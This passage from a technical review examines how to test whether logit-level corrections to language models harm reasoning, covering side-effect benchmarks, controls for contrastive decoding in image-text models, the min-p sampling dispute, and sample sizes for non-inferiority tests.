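Reading the wrong answers closely can show where the reasoning failed. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model with 3-bit weights got 265 of 500 problems wrong. In 139 of these, it had found the right answer and then abandoned it. The hesitation penalty cut such cases to 58 and total errors to 194, so other errors rose slightly, from 126 to 136. Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the errors, after tuning its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time.

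Calibration describes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be correct. An output-layer correction can upset this without changing a single answer, because it changes the probabilities that many systems use as a measure of confidence. One common test sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

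$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\big|$$

Here group $g$ contains $n_g$ of the $N$ answers. AA-Omniscience, a related test of 3,000 questions from Artificial Analysis, scores accuracy and hallucination separately. A correction that makes a model guess more often could improve its accuracy score and worsen its hallucination score.

Repeated attempts at the same problem show two kinds of loss. Pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts, shows whether a model can still solve hard problems, while the chance that all $k$ attempts are correct shows how reliable it is on easy ones. If a correction lowers the success rate on an easy problem from 98% to 96%, the chance of at least one success in four attempts stays above 99.99%, but the chance of four successes falls from 92% to 85%.

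*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of reliability with 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but on average they got every attempt at every variant right in only 85.8% of the groups. Most of the errors involved images, so the text questions leave less room for improvement than the overall score suggests. Still, requiring every attempt and variant to be correct can make an otherwise saturated benchmark useful again.

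Correct answers can also provide evidence about ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* asked a language model to compare pairs of correct solutions from different models. These comparisons predicted how well 16 models would do on harder problems, with 5.3 times less squared error than a baseline that used only the saturated scores. A developer could compare solutions from the base and corrected models in the same way, but the judging model might mistake a change in style for a change in ability. The method underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, whose style was unfamiliar.

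### SteerScope, a model for broad testing

The broadest published test of side effects concerns activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations instead of its logits. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced a suite called SteerScope and used it to test 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison, on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model bring up a given concept. For most methods, the concepts came from a list of 500.

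SteerScope has 15 metrics. One rates how clearly the concept appears in the answer, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness, harmful compliance, and needless refusal. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

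Most steering methods were tested at 14 strengths, so the results form a curve of side effects against intended effect. A method therefore cannot look harmless just because its developers chose a weak setting. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. The A-PSR method raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, while the eleven side-effect metrics worsened by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges, respectively.

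The prompting baseline instructed the model in writing to bring up the concept. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects on average. This result didn't depend on giving the eleven metrics equal weight. Prompting kept this position in more than 99.8% of a million random reweightings on both models, although this fell to 89% and 92% when a few metrics carried most of the weight. Developers of logit corrections could run the same comparison by asking the model to avoid stereotypes, or to answer briefly, and measuring the side effects.

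Prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish exposed further damage that a test of the intended effect alone would have missed. The smaller model usually expressed the concept about as strongly as it did in English. But for 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect, its answers lost more relevance than in English, and for 9 they lost more fluency. With a method called HyperSteer, the concept gain was 0.79 in English and 0.80 in the other languages, while the loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72.

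Some weak interventions raised MMLU scores, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. So a small improvement under a correction doesn't show that the correction leaves reasoning unaffected. The correction's direction may just happen to suit the benchmark used.

SteerScope would need changes before it could test an output-layer correction. Five of its eleven side-effect metrics compare the logits of candidate answers, so a fixed bias that adds the same amount to each candidate's logit would leave all five unchanged. Its mathematics problems come only from the easiest level of the MATH benchmark, and it does not measure answer length or count unfinished answers. A claim that reasoning is preserved also needs the separate scores, because mathematics makes up one eleventh of the average. If accuracy there fell by 11 points and nothing else changed, the average would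 worsen by only 1 point.

### Searching for unexpected changes

Every benchmark tests for a change that somebody anticipated. Pope and colleagues built an automated search for unexpected changes. It sorts a large collection of prompts into groups by topic, then has the original and altered models answer each prompt. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and proposes a description of how the two models differ. A second language model uses that description to guess which model wrote each of a set of new answers. The search keeps a description only if it improves these guesses by a statistically significant amount, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

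To check the method, they secretly instructed one of two identical models to adopt a personality trait. The search found the trait in every run, for all 36 traits, even though it used only prompts about other subjects. Each proposed description cost about 9 cents to generate and test, so 135 would cost about $12.

The results depend heavily on the prompts. In one case, developers had trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books. The search found no reliable differences across 135 groups of prompts about personality, but it found about ten across 50 groups of sentence openings about people and other subjects. The altered model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong.

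The published tests all involved changes to weights or prompts, but the search uses only the two models' text, so it could work for logit corrections too. The prompts would have to include reasoning problems as well as ordinary requests unrelated to the correction's target. The search might show, for example, that the corrected model no longer checks its arithmetic, or that it ignores one of two conditions in a question. The developer could then build a conventional test for that fault. Because the search relies on typical answers, it may miss failures that are rare but serious.

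## Which controls show what a correction is really doing?

A benchmark score shows whether a correction changed a model's results, but not why. For example, several contrastive decoding methods for models that read both images and text raised scores on a standard hallucination test, but later experiments produced similar gains with changes unrelated to hallucination. The controls used in those experiments also suit claims that a correction preserves reasoning, because a gain from one part of a correction can hide a loss from another.

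### Contrastive decoding for images

An image-and-text model sometimes describes objects that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination. For example, it may mention a fork beside a plate because forks and plates often appear together. Contrastive methods run the model twice, once normally and once in a condition meant to make hallucination worse. They then apply the usual contrastive rule, with the second run replacing the small amateur model and a correction strength that is usually 1.

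Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image in the second run. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image but adds a misleading instruction, such as telling the model that it is a confused object detector. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that received the least attention. All three use the plausibility constraint, which removes tokens far less probable than the top one.

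Most of this work uses two benchmarks, POPE and CHAIR. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the correct answer is yes for exactly half of them. In its three versions, the absent objects are random, popular, or adversarial (likely to appear in such a scene). CHAIR compares captions with a list of the objects in each image. Its main score is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object, so lower is better.

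### A push towards "Yes"

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B on photos from two collections, COCO and GQA, using greedy decoding:

| Questions | Measure | No correction | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| COCO, random | "Yes" answers | 39.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| GQA, adversarial | Accuracy | 80.9% | 78.0% | 79.9% |
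| GQA, adversarial | "Yes" answers | 54.0% | 63.3% | 57.8% |

Both methods made the model answer "Yes" more often on both sets. This helped on COCO, where the model had been answering "Yes" too rarely, but hurt on GQA, where it was already doing so too often.

The table also shows how often the model answered "Yes" when the object was absent. Because half the questions should get a "Yes", this rate equals the share of "Yes" answers minus the accuracy, plus 50 points. VCD is designed to reduce hallucination, but it raised this rate from 2.1% to 7.8% on COCO and from 23.1% to 35.3% on GQA. Accuracy on COCO rose only because the model also recognised more of the objects that were present.

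The second run causes this. Noise hides objects, so the model answered "Yes" to only 28.2% of the COCO questions when given the noisy image. Subtracting logits that favor "No" pushes the answer towards "Yes", regardless of what the picture shows.

To confirm this, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that were not designed to reduce hallucination. One changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. It scored 89.6% on the COCO questions, a point more than VCD. The other adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. With the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, it scored 90.2%, against 89.2% for VCD.

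### A filter that makes sampling more like greedy decoding

Yin and colleagues' second finding concerns experiments that use sampling, which is a poor choice for yes-or-no questions. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling lowered LLaVA's accuracy on the COCO questions from 87.1% to 83.6%. A method tested only against sampling can therefore gain up to 3.5 points just by making the model choose its top answer more consistently.

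The plausibility constraint can raise accuracy by removing a wrong answer that sampling would sometimes pick. In one example, a model asked about a cell phone that is not in the picture gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. With the cut-off at one tenth of the top probability, or 9.1%, the constraint removes "Yes" and the model always answers correctly.

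Applying the constraint without any contrast produced much of the reported gain. On GQA questions about popular objects, accuracy was 77.3% with plain sampling, 78.6% with the constraint alone and 78.7% with VCD. On COCO questions about random objects, the constraint accounted for 1.8 points of VCD's 4.2-point gain, and the rest came with a rise in "Yes" answers from 39.8% to 46.4%. Under greedy decoding, where the constraint alone changes nothing, VCD raised the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 21.6% to 25.4%.

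### Replacing the correction with a constant

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether the corrections used any information about the image. On a yes-or-no question, a correction amounts to one number, the change it makes to the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits. They replaced that number with a single constant for all 9,000 COCO questions. Greedy decoding without correction scored 85.49% in the VCD experiment and 85.47% in the other two.

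| Method | Actual correction | Its own average, used as a constant | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04% | 86.48% | 86.86% |
| ICD | 85.04% | 84.93% | 86.89% |
| SID | 85.89% | 86.43% | 86.89% |

The best constant beat every contrastive method, although it contains no information about any picture. Bendre and colleagues chose it on the same questions they used to score it, which slightly inflates its score, but tuning one number on 9,000 questions leaves little room for overfitting. Replacing VCD and SID with their own averages, which were not tuned for accuracy, improved both, so the part of those corrections that varied from picture to picture did more harm than good here.

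### Does the correction pick out the errors?

A correction that reduces hallucination should move false "Yes" answers away from "Yes" more than true ones. Bendre and colleagues measured this with a selectivity score, the probability that a correction moves a randomly chosen false "Yes" further from "Yes" than a randomly chosen true one. A score of 0.5 means the correction separates the two no better than chance.

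VCD scored 0.523, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55. It pushed 96.5% of the false "Yes" answers further towards "Yes". ICD scored 0.639, but its average shifts for the two groups differed by only 0.11 logits. The median gap between "Yes" and "No" was 3.16, so a difference that small can rarely change an answer.

SID is harder to judge. Its selectivity score was 0.691, and it pushed true "Yes" answers up by 3.11 on average and false ones by 1.61, a difference big enough to matter. The paper dismisses this difference partly because whether an answer was a hallucination explained less than 3% of the variation in SID's push. But only 7% of the "Yes" answers were false, and with groups that unequal, a selectivity score of 0.69 would normally correspond to only about 3% of the variation. SID may therefore contain some useful information, although not enough to beat a constant.

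A score near chance can also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect a selective effect, so Bendre and colleagues tried it on effects they had planted. They estimated from the model's internal state whether each object was present, and built an artificial correction that lowered "Yes" when the object was probably absent. This artificial correction scored about 0.89. They then added a small selective push to each real correction and increased it until the score rose clearly. For VCD this took a push of 0.15, while VCD's average shift was 3.64, or 24 times as large. For ICD and SID the ratios were 9 and 18. The test would therefore have detected a selective effect much smaller than the shifts these methods make.

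### The filter alone, and random noise

Bendre and colleagues also tested captions, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These are the shares of captions that mention an absent object:

| Condition | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
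| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on every model. VCD and SID include the same constraint, so comparing them with the constraint alone isolates the effect of the contrast. On Qwen2.5-VL, VCD's captions were 2.4 points better than those from plain sampling but 5.3 points worse than those from the constraint alone, so adding the contrast made them worse. Only SID on LLaVA beat the constraint alone, by 1.6 points.

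Another control replaced the contrast with random numbers with the same mean and spread, and kept the constraint. With noise matched to VCD, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions mentioned an absent object, against 57.2% with VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, the figure was 51.5%, against 51.8% with SID itself. So the specific values that VCD adds to the logits did worse than random ones. The noise is only a rough match, though, because a real correction may move related tokens together.

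The count of how often each correction raised an absent object's logit is less convincing evidence. VCD raised it for 66.5% of the absent objects that LLaVA mentioned, but a token can lose probability even when its logit rises, if other logits rise more. The count also covers only words the model went on to write, which favors words whose logits were raised.

The study has other limits. The selectivity and constant tests cover one 7-billion-parameter model and one benchmark. The correction strength was always 1. CHAIR recognises only 80 kinds of object, so it misses hallucinations of anything else.

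### A partial defence of contrastive decoding

In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that the constraint and the push towards "Yes" distort the usual scores, but argue that some contrastive methods do favour objects that are actually in the image. They show a model 2,000 photos, each with five candidate objects, only one of which is present, and measure whether the correction raises the present object's logit relative to the average of the other four. A general push towards "Yes" cannot affect this measure.

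They also tested a fourth method, AvisC, whose second run keeps only the image parts that drew unusually strong attention. These are the results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which scored 71.1% with no correction:

| Method | Moves in the right direction | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy, strength 1 | Accuracy, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6% | 100 | 62 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
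| ICD | 93.6% | 8 | 135 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81 | 288 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 15 | 255 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The VCD results are consistent with the critics' view. The other results suggest that a contrast can carry information about the image, at least on some models. On InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B, ICD lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%.

However, every condition used sampling at a temperature of 1, and a contrast can improve sampled answers even if it adds no information about the image. Suppose the degraded run halves every logit. At a strength of 1, the corrected logits are $z + (z - 0.5z) = 1.5z$, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.67. The order of the objects stays the same, but sampling picks the top one more often. The correction also appears to move in the right direction wherever the model already favoured the object that is in the image. A greedy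 baseline would separate this sharpening from a real improvement.

On the POPE benchmark, ordinary greedy decoding did better than sampling with AvisC. Chen and colleagues found that, with sampling, AvisC raised correct "Yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% of questions about present objects and cut false "Yes" answers from 8.1% to 7.0% of questions about absent objects. For the same model with greedy decoding, the counts that Bendre and colleagues report work out to 76.7% and 5.7%.

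### From hallucination to reasoning

A developer who claims that a correction preserves reasoning hopes to find no difference, so any unrelated gain makes the claim look stronger. In the DoLa tests by He and colleagues, for example, the plausibility constraint raised Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score enough to hide a small loss from the contrast.

Each control therefore has a counterpart for reasoning:

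| Control | What to run on the reasoning problems | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched decoding | Both models with the same prompt, temperature, filters and token limit, plus a greedy run of each | Different settings hid a loss |
| Filter alone | The candidate filter without the bias | A gain from the filter offset harm from the bias |
| Averaged correction | Each token's average bias, applied at every step | The rule's response to context made no difference |
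| Random correction | A random bias that changes the output equally often | The problems tolerate any change of that size |
| Planted loss | A change already known to reduce accuracy slightly | The test could not have detected a loss |
| Prompt | An instruction with the same effect on the target | A written request would do the job with less harm |

The order of operations must also match, because temperature rescales any bias added before it, and a filter may keep different tokens depending on whether it runs before or after the bias.

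Random corrections need to be matched to the real one. For a fixed bias, a developer can shuffle the values among tokens that occur about equally often in the model's solutions. Otherwise, most of the large values would land on tokens that almost never appear, as may have happened with the random-token penalty of Lotfi and colleagues. The developer can then scale the shuffled bias until it produces the same average KL divergence from the base model as the real correction, measured on the same solutions. Several shuffles are better than one, because a single shuffle might penalise a digit or a common symbol.

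If the real correction and the shuffled ones all leave accuracy unchanged, the problems are probably insensitive to changes of that size, and the result is weak evidence about this correction in particular. If the shuffled ones reduce accuracy and the real one does not, that is good evidence that the correction avoids tokens the reasoning depends on. If the real one reduces accuracy more than the shuffled ones, some of the damage comes from its choice of tokens.

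The planted loss should resemble the harm the correction might cause. One option is to make the model use its second-choice word at a small share of steps, and raise that share until accuracy on a separate set of problems falls by 2 points. If the main evaluation then shows no difference between this damaged model and the original, it can't support a claim that the correction lowers accuracy by less than 2 points.

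Comparing a correction with a prompt is fair only when both have the same effect on the target behavior. Suppose an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduces stereotyped answers from 30% to 20%. A developer can then find the correction strength that also gives 20% and compare reasoning scores at that strength. This comparison is worth making because the activation-steering methods in SteerScope could not beat the prompting baseline.

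A correction can also act indirectly, by changing the text that the model reads later. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA continue captions from a plain opening and from one with extra descriptive words but no extra objects. The extra words raised the share of continuations that mentioned an object absent from the image from 20.0% to 31.7%. In a reasoning test, the developer can separate direct and indirect effects by applying the correction only during the working, only during the final answer, or throughout. If accuracy falls only when the correction is active during the working, the correction is harming the final answer indirectly, by changing the working that precedes it.

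### Correction strength

Testing a method at only one strength can be misleading. In the table above, SID beat ICD by 4 points at a strength of 1 but trailed it by 6 at a strength of 3. A full sweep should run from zero to well beyond the strength intended for use. At zero, the output should match the base model's exactly, so any difference points to a programming error. Negative strengths are also useful because if accuracy rises in one direction and falls in the other, the correction does affect reasoning, even if it happens to help on this benchmark.

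The developer must report the benefit and the reasoning score at the same strength, with all other settings unchanged. In He and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B, DoLa with late layers made answers more truthful but lowered the GSM8K score by 10.8 points, whereas early layers lowered it by only 2.4. Reporting the truthfulness gain from late layers beside the GSM8K score from early layers would combine results that no single setting produced. The same mistake is possible whenever a paper reports its benefit at a high strength and its reasoning score at a low one.

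Plotting the effect on the target against the change in reasoning accuracy, with one point for each correction strength, avoids this. A reader who needs to halve the number of stereotyped answers can then see how much reasoning accuracy would be lost.

A correction's strength needs to be chosen on data used for neither fitting nor scoring. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* fits its corrections on one set of documents, uses a second set to decide when to stop, and reports results on a third. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best bias found this way repaired 9.8% of the damage under study. A simpler correction fitted directly to the scoring text appeared to repair 15.8%. The gap doesn't measure overfitting alone, because the fitting methods also differ, but the higher figure doesn't show how well the correction would work on new text.

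A preservation claim has the same fault if the developer picks the correction strength that scores best on the reasoning benchmark and then reports that score. The developer should choose the strength using separate target examples and reasoning problems, then keep it fixed for the final benchmark.

### Fitting the same correction to the undamaged model

*Less Loss, Fixed Weights* also introduces a control that matters for any correction fitted to repair a fault. Models trained further, on instructions or mathematics for example, often get worse at predicting ordinary web text. To test how much of this forgetting a fixed change to the logits can undo, the paper fits a bias for each of the 4,096 most frequent tokens, with or without a change of temperature, and measures how much of the loss disappears.

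The difficulty is that a correction fitted to web text could improve almost any model's predictions of web text, including those of a model that had forgotten nothing. The paper therefore fits the same kind of correction to the original model and counts only the extra benefit to the damaged one:

$$S = 1 - \frac{L'_{\text{damaged}} - L'_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

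Here $L$ is the average prediction loss per token, and $L'$ is the loss after each model has received its own correction. Suppose correction reduces the original model's loss from 2.50 to 2.45 and the damaged model's from 2.90 to 2.75. If only the damaged model is corrected, the correction seems to recover 0.15 of the 0.40 gap, or 37.5%. But when both are corrected, the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.30, so the symmetric share is 25%.

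The paper covers 14 pairs of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. These are some of the results:

| Model after further training | Loss gap, nats per token | Recovered by bias | Recovered by bias and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 0.354 | 3.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.050 | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 0.135 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Math | 0.485 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
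| Qwen2.5 1.5B Math | 0.796 | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The two mathematics models lost the most and recovered almost nothing. Bias alone never recovered more than 9.8%. When the bias could cover the whole vocabulary instead of only the most frequent tokens, the best choice for every released model was no bias. Temperature seems to account for most of the larger recoveries, but it was not fitted alone, so its exact contribution is unknown.

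A simulation shows that even a large recovery would not reveal the cause of the damage. It added random noise to the weights of a small artificial model, with no planted bias or temperature change, and the combined correction still recovered 29%. When the text also came from a shifted distribution, the correction seemed to recover 47.4% when measured on the damaged model alone, but 29.9% by the symmetric measure, because the other 17.5 points came from adapting to the text.

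These figures concern the prediction of web text, not reasoning, but the same control can strengthen a claim that reasoning is preserved. Suppose a debiased model matches the base model's score on GSM8K. The developer could fit the same kind of correction to the base model solely to improve that score. If this adds 3 points, perhaps by making the model stop at the right place, the debiasing correction may have brought a similar gain and lost it through worse reasoning. The equal scores would then be weaker evidence of preservation. A symmetric measure can also hide improvements that both models share, so developers should report the separate scores alongside it.

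### Unequal tuning and the min-p dispute

A baseline also needs as much tuning as the method it competes with. This was at the centre of a dispute over min-p, a sampling rule that Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, presented as better than the usual alternatives. Min-p is essentially the plausibility constraint used on its own, as the paper acknowledges. These are its GSM8K scores for Mistral 7B:

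| Sampling rule | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 29.6% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% |

Min-p scores much higher than top-p at a temperature of 1.5, but somebody who wants correct answers would choose a temperature of 0.7, where top-p scores slightly higher.

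*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence for min-p and found that, in one comparison of creative writing judged by a language model, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain temperature sampling. The reported min-p score was the higher of two (52.01, against 50.14), while the reported top-p score was the lower of two (50.07, against 50.43).

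They then ran GSM8K on nine models, each before and after instruction tuning, with 31 temperatures and six settings for each filter. To tune each rule equally, they drew the same number of settings for each, kept the best score, and repeated this 150 times. Min-p had no consistent advantage. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three. After the min-p team pointed out that the prompt format suited only Llama models, a second run with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two Gemma 2 models.

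The later version of the min-p paper still claims an advantage and defends comparisons at a fixed temperature on the grounds that users often choose a temperature first. Such comparisons are reasonable for users who have to sample at a high temperature, for instance to get varied stories, but they don't support a claim about the best accuracy each rule can reach. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only one of the paper's benchmarks in this way, and add that new evidence could change their conclusion.

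The same imbalance can hide a loss of reasoning. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten equally good settings will score about 1.5 points above its true level on average. A base model run once gets no such boost, so a correction that lowers the true score by 1.5 points can appear to have no effect. A developer who tries ten correction strengths should also try ten settings of the base model, report how many of each were tried, and rerun the best of each on new problems.

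## How large a test does a claim of no loss need?

A developer typically needs several thousand test items to show that a correction lowers accuracy by less than 1 point. Thirty competition problems are too few, and a few hundred items can rule out only losses larger than about 2 to 4 points. The number needed depends on how many answers switch between right and wrong, and on how small a loss the developer wants to rule out.

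### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

Suppose a developer runs the base and corrected models once each on the same 200 problems:

| | Corrected model right | Corrected model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 133 | 11 |
| Base model wrong | 7 | 49 |

Accuracy fell from 72% to 70%. Behind that change are 11 losses and 7 gains, which makes 18 flips, or 9% of the items.

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar worked out how to test whether such a fall could be due to chance. The test uses only the 18 items on which the models disagree, because the other 182 don't affect the difference. If the models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the number of losses behaves like the number of heads in 18 coin tosses. The probability of 11 or more heads, called the p-value, is 24%, and by convention a result is significant only if its p-value is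 below 5%. The developer could therefore truthfully write that the correction caused no significant loss.

But with 18 flips, the result is significant only if at least 13 are losses, a net drop of 4 points. If the correction really lowers accuracy by 2 points, a test with 18 flips will detect the loss only about one time in four. Smaller tests can miss even larger drops. With four flips, the p-value is 6.25% even if all four are losses, so a model could fall from 24 to 20 correct answers on a 30-problem competition, a drop of 13 points, without the result being significant.

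A non-significant result is consistent with both equal performance and too little data, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) points out. Too little data is common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* examined 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. In 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones, the data showed neither a significant difference nor equality to within 2 points.

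### The standard error of a paired comparison

The 200-item test is more informative if the developer asks how large the loss could be. To answer that, score each item +1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 for no change. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains among $N$ items, the estimated loss is the average score:

$$\hat\delta = \frac{b - c}{N}$$

The variance of a single item's score is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The square is 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, so its average is the flip rate $f$, and the variance is $f - \delta^2$. When the true accuracies are equal, $\delta$ is zero and the standard error of the estimated loss is

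$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{f/N}$$

For 200 items and a flip rate of 9%, this is 2.1 points. If the true loss is 2 points, $\delta^2$ is 0.0004, much smaller than the flip rate of 0.09, so the formula still works well.

If the developer ignored the pairing and treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of problems, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and the test would need more than four times as many items to be equally precise. Pairing requires no extra testing, but it does require the right-or-wrong result for every item, not just the averages.

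The formula is unreliable when flips are rare. With no flips in 200 items, it gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the correction is certainly harmless. But a correction that causes losses on 1.5% of all items would still show no losses in a sample of 200 about 5% of the time. Newcombe's score interval for paired proportions avoids this problem. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses it to test whether control policies have equivalent success rates at a fast setting and a slower one on matched trials.

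### Testing against a margin

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the correction costs at least a set amount, the non-inferiority margin $m$, and the developer has to show that the data contradict this. The usual rule adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimated loss, which gives an upper limit with 95% confidence, and requires that

$$\hat\delta + 1.645\,\text{SE} < m$$

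In the example, the upper limit on the loss is 2 plus 3.5, or 5.5 points, so the developer can claim a loss below 6 points but not below 5. If the 18 flips had split evenly, the observed change would have been zero, but the upper limit would still have been 3.5 points.

An equivalence test rules out both losses and gains larger than the margin. It runs a one-sided test in each direction, so the interval from 1.645 standard errors below the estimate to 1.645 above it must lie entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. This suits a team that wants to replace one model with another without noticeable change. A non-inferiority test is enough for the claim that a correction does not harm reasoning.

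A significance test and a non-inferiority test can give any combination of results. *Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026), which studies shortening prompts before sending them to a cloud model, reports both for the same 121 prompts. The drop in answer quality was not significant (p = 0.21). Only the non-inferiority test supports a claim about quality, because it ruled out a drop of 1 point on a 15-point scale (p = 0.01). The paper's figures imply an average drop of about 0.35 points and an upper limit of about 0.8, so the test would have failed with a stricter margin of 0.5.

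*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorts its comparisons into three verdicts: a significant difference larger than the margin, equivalence within the margin, and undetermined. Reports on corrections could use the same labels, because without an "undetermined" verdict, small tests tend to be treated as evidence of no harm. Reporting an upper limit on the effect is even more useful, because readers can then apply their own margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), for example, tested whether models can detect that somebody has altered their internal computation. It found no significant advantage over guessing and reports that any advantage is smaller than 0.15 percentage points on its measure.

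### Choosing the margin

Developers have to set the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer who measures an upper limit of 1.8 points can declare 2 points negligible. Krishnamachari recommends tying the margin to something practical, such as a service agreement, rather than picking a round number. None of the published claims that *Certifying Compressed Language Models* audited had stated a margin in advance.

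For a deployed model, the acceptable loss depends on how many extra wrong answers users can tolerate. A loss of 1 percentage point means 10,000 more wrong answers per million requests, whatever the starting accuracy. But that loss raises the number of errors by a fifth for a model with 95% accuracy, and removes a tenth of the problems a model with 10% accuracy could solve. A developer may therefore want a tighter margin for either model than for one that gets half its problems right.

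Another approach is to set the margin by the base model's own variation between runs. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a compressed model as lossless in practice if its accuracy stays within that range. This margin is not arbitrary, but it is loosest for the noisiest tests. On 30 competition problems, the score can move by several points between runs, so a loss of several points would pass. A lasting loss within that range also differs from random variation because it does not average out over many requests.

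The margin also has to suit the claim. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared puzzle-solving accuracy in English and Korean, using a margin of 10 points fixed in advance. The observed differences ran from −2.7 to +5.0 points, and the paper concluded that the two languages were equivalent within that margin. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for comparing languages, but as a standard for preserved reasoning it would allow a model's accuracy to fall from 80% to 71%.

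Small permitted losses can also add up. If a company updates its correction five times and each version may be 1 point worse than the last, the fifth could be 5 points worse than the base model. Comparing every version with the original base model prevents this.

### How many items?

With a flip rate of 9%, the size of the test sets these limits:

| Items | Standard error | Upper limit on the loss if the observed change is zero |
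|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 points | 9.0 points |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 5,600 | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 25,000 | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

For 30 items the formula is only a rough guide, since it expects fewer than three flips.

It may seem that about 2,400 items are enough for a 1-point margin, because that is where the upper limit reaches 1 point. But the observed change will rarely be exactly zero. Even if the correction is harmless, chance will produce a small apparent loss about half the time, and then the test will fail. The probability that a harmless correction passes is the test's power, and researchers usually plan for 80%. That requires room for another 0.842 standard errors:

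$$N = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 f}{m^2} \approx \frac{6.18 f}{m^2}$$

At a flip rate of 9% and a margin of 1 point, the result is about 5,600 items. Doubling the flip rate doubles the number of items, and halving the margin quadruples it:

| Flip rate | Margin of 0.5 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7,400 | 1,900 | 460 |
| 9% | 22,300 | 5,600 | 1,400 |
| 18% | 44,500 | 11,100 | 2,800 |

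All of these figures assume that the true loss is zero. If it is half a point, only half of a 1-point margin is left, and the test needs about 22,300 items instead of 5,600.

A two-sided equivalence test needs more items, about 7,700 at a 9% flip rate and a 1-point margin, because chance can push the estimate too far in either direction. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses the formula above for two-sided tests and states that it gives 80% power. The formula gives only about 60% power for those tests, so the paper's item counts fit non-inferiority tests better.

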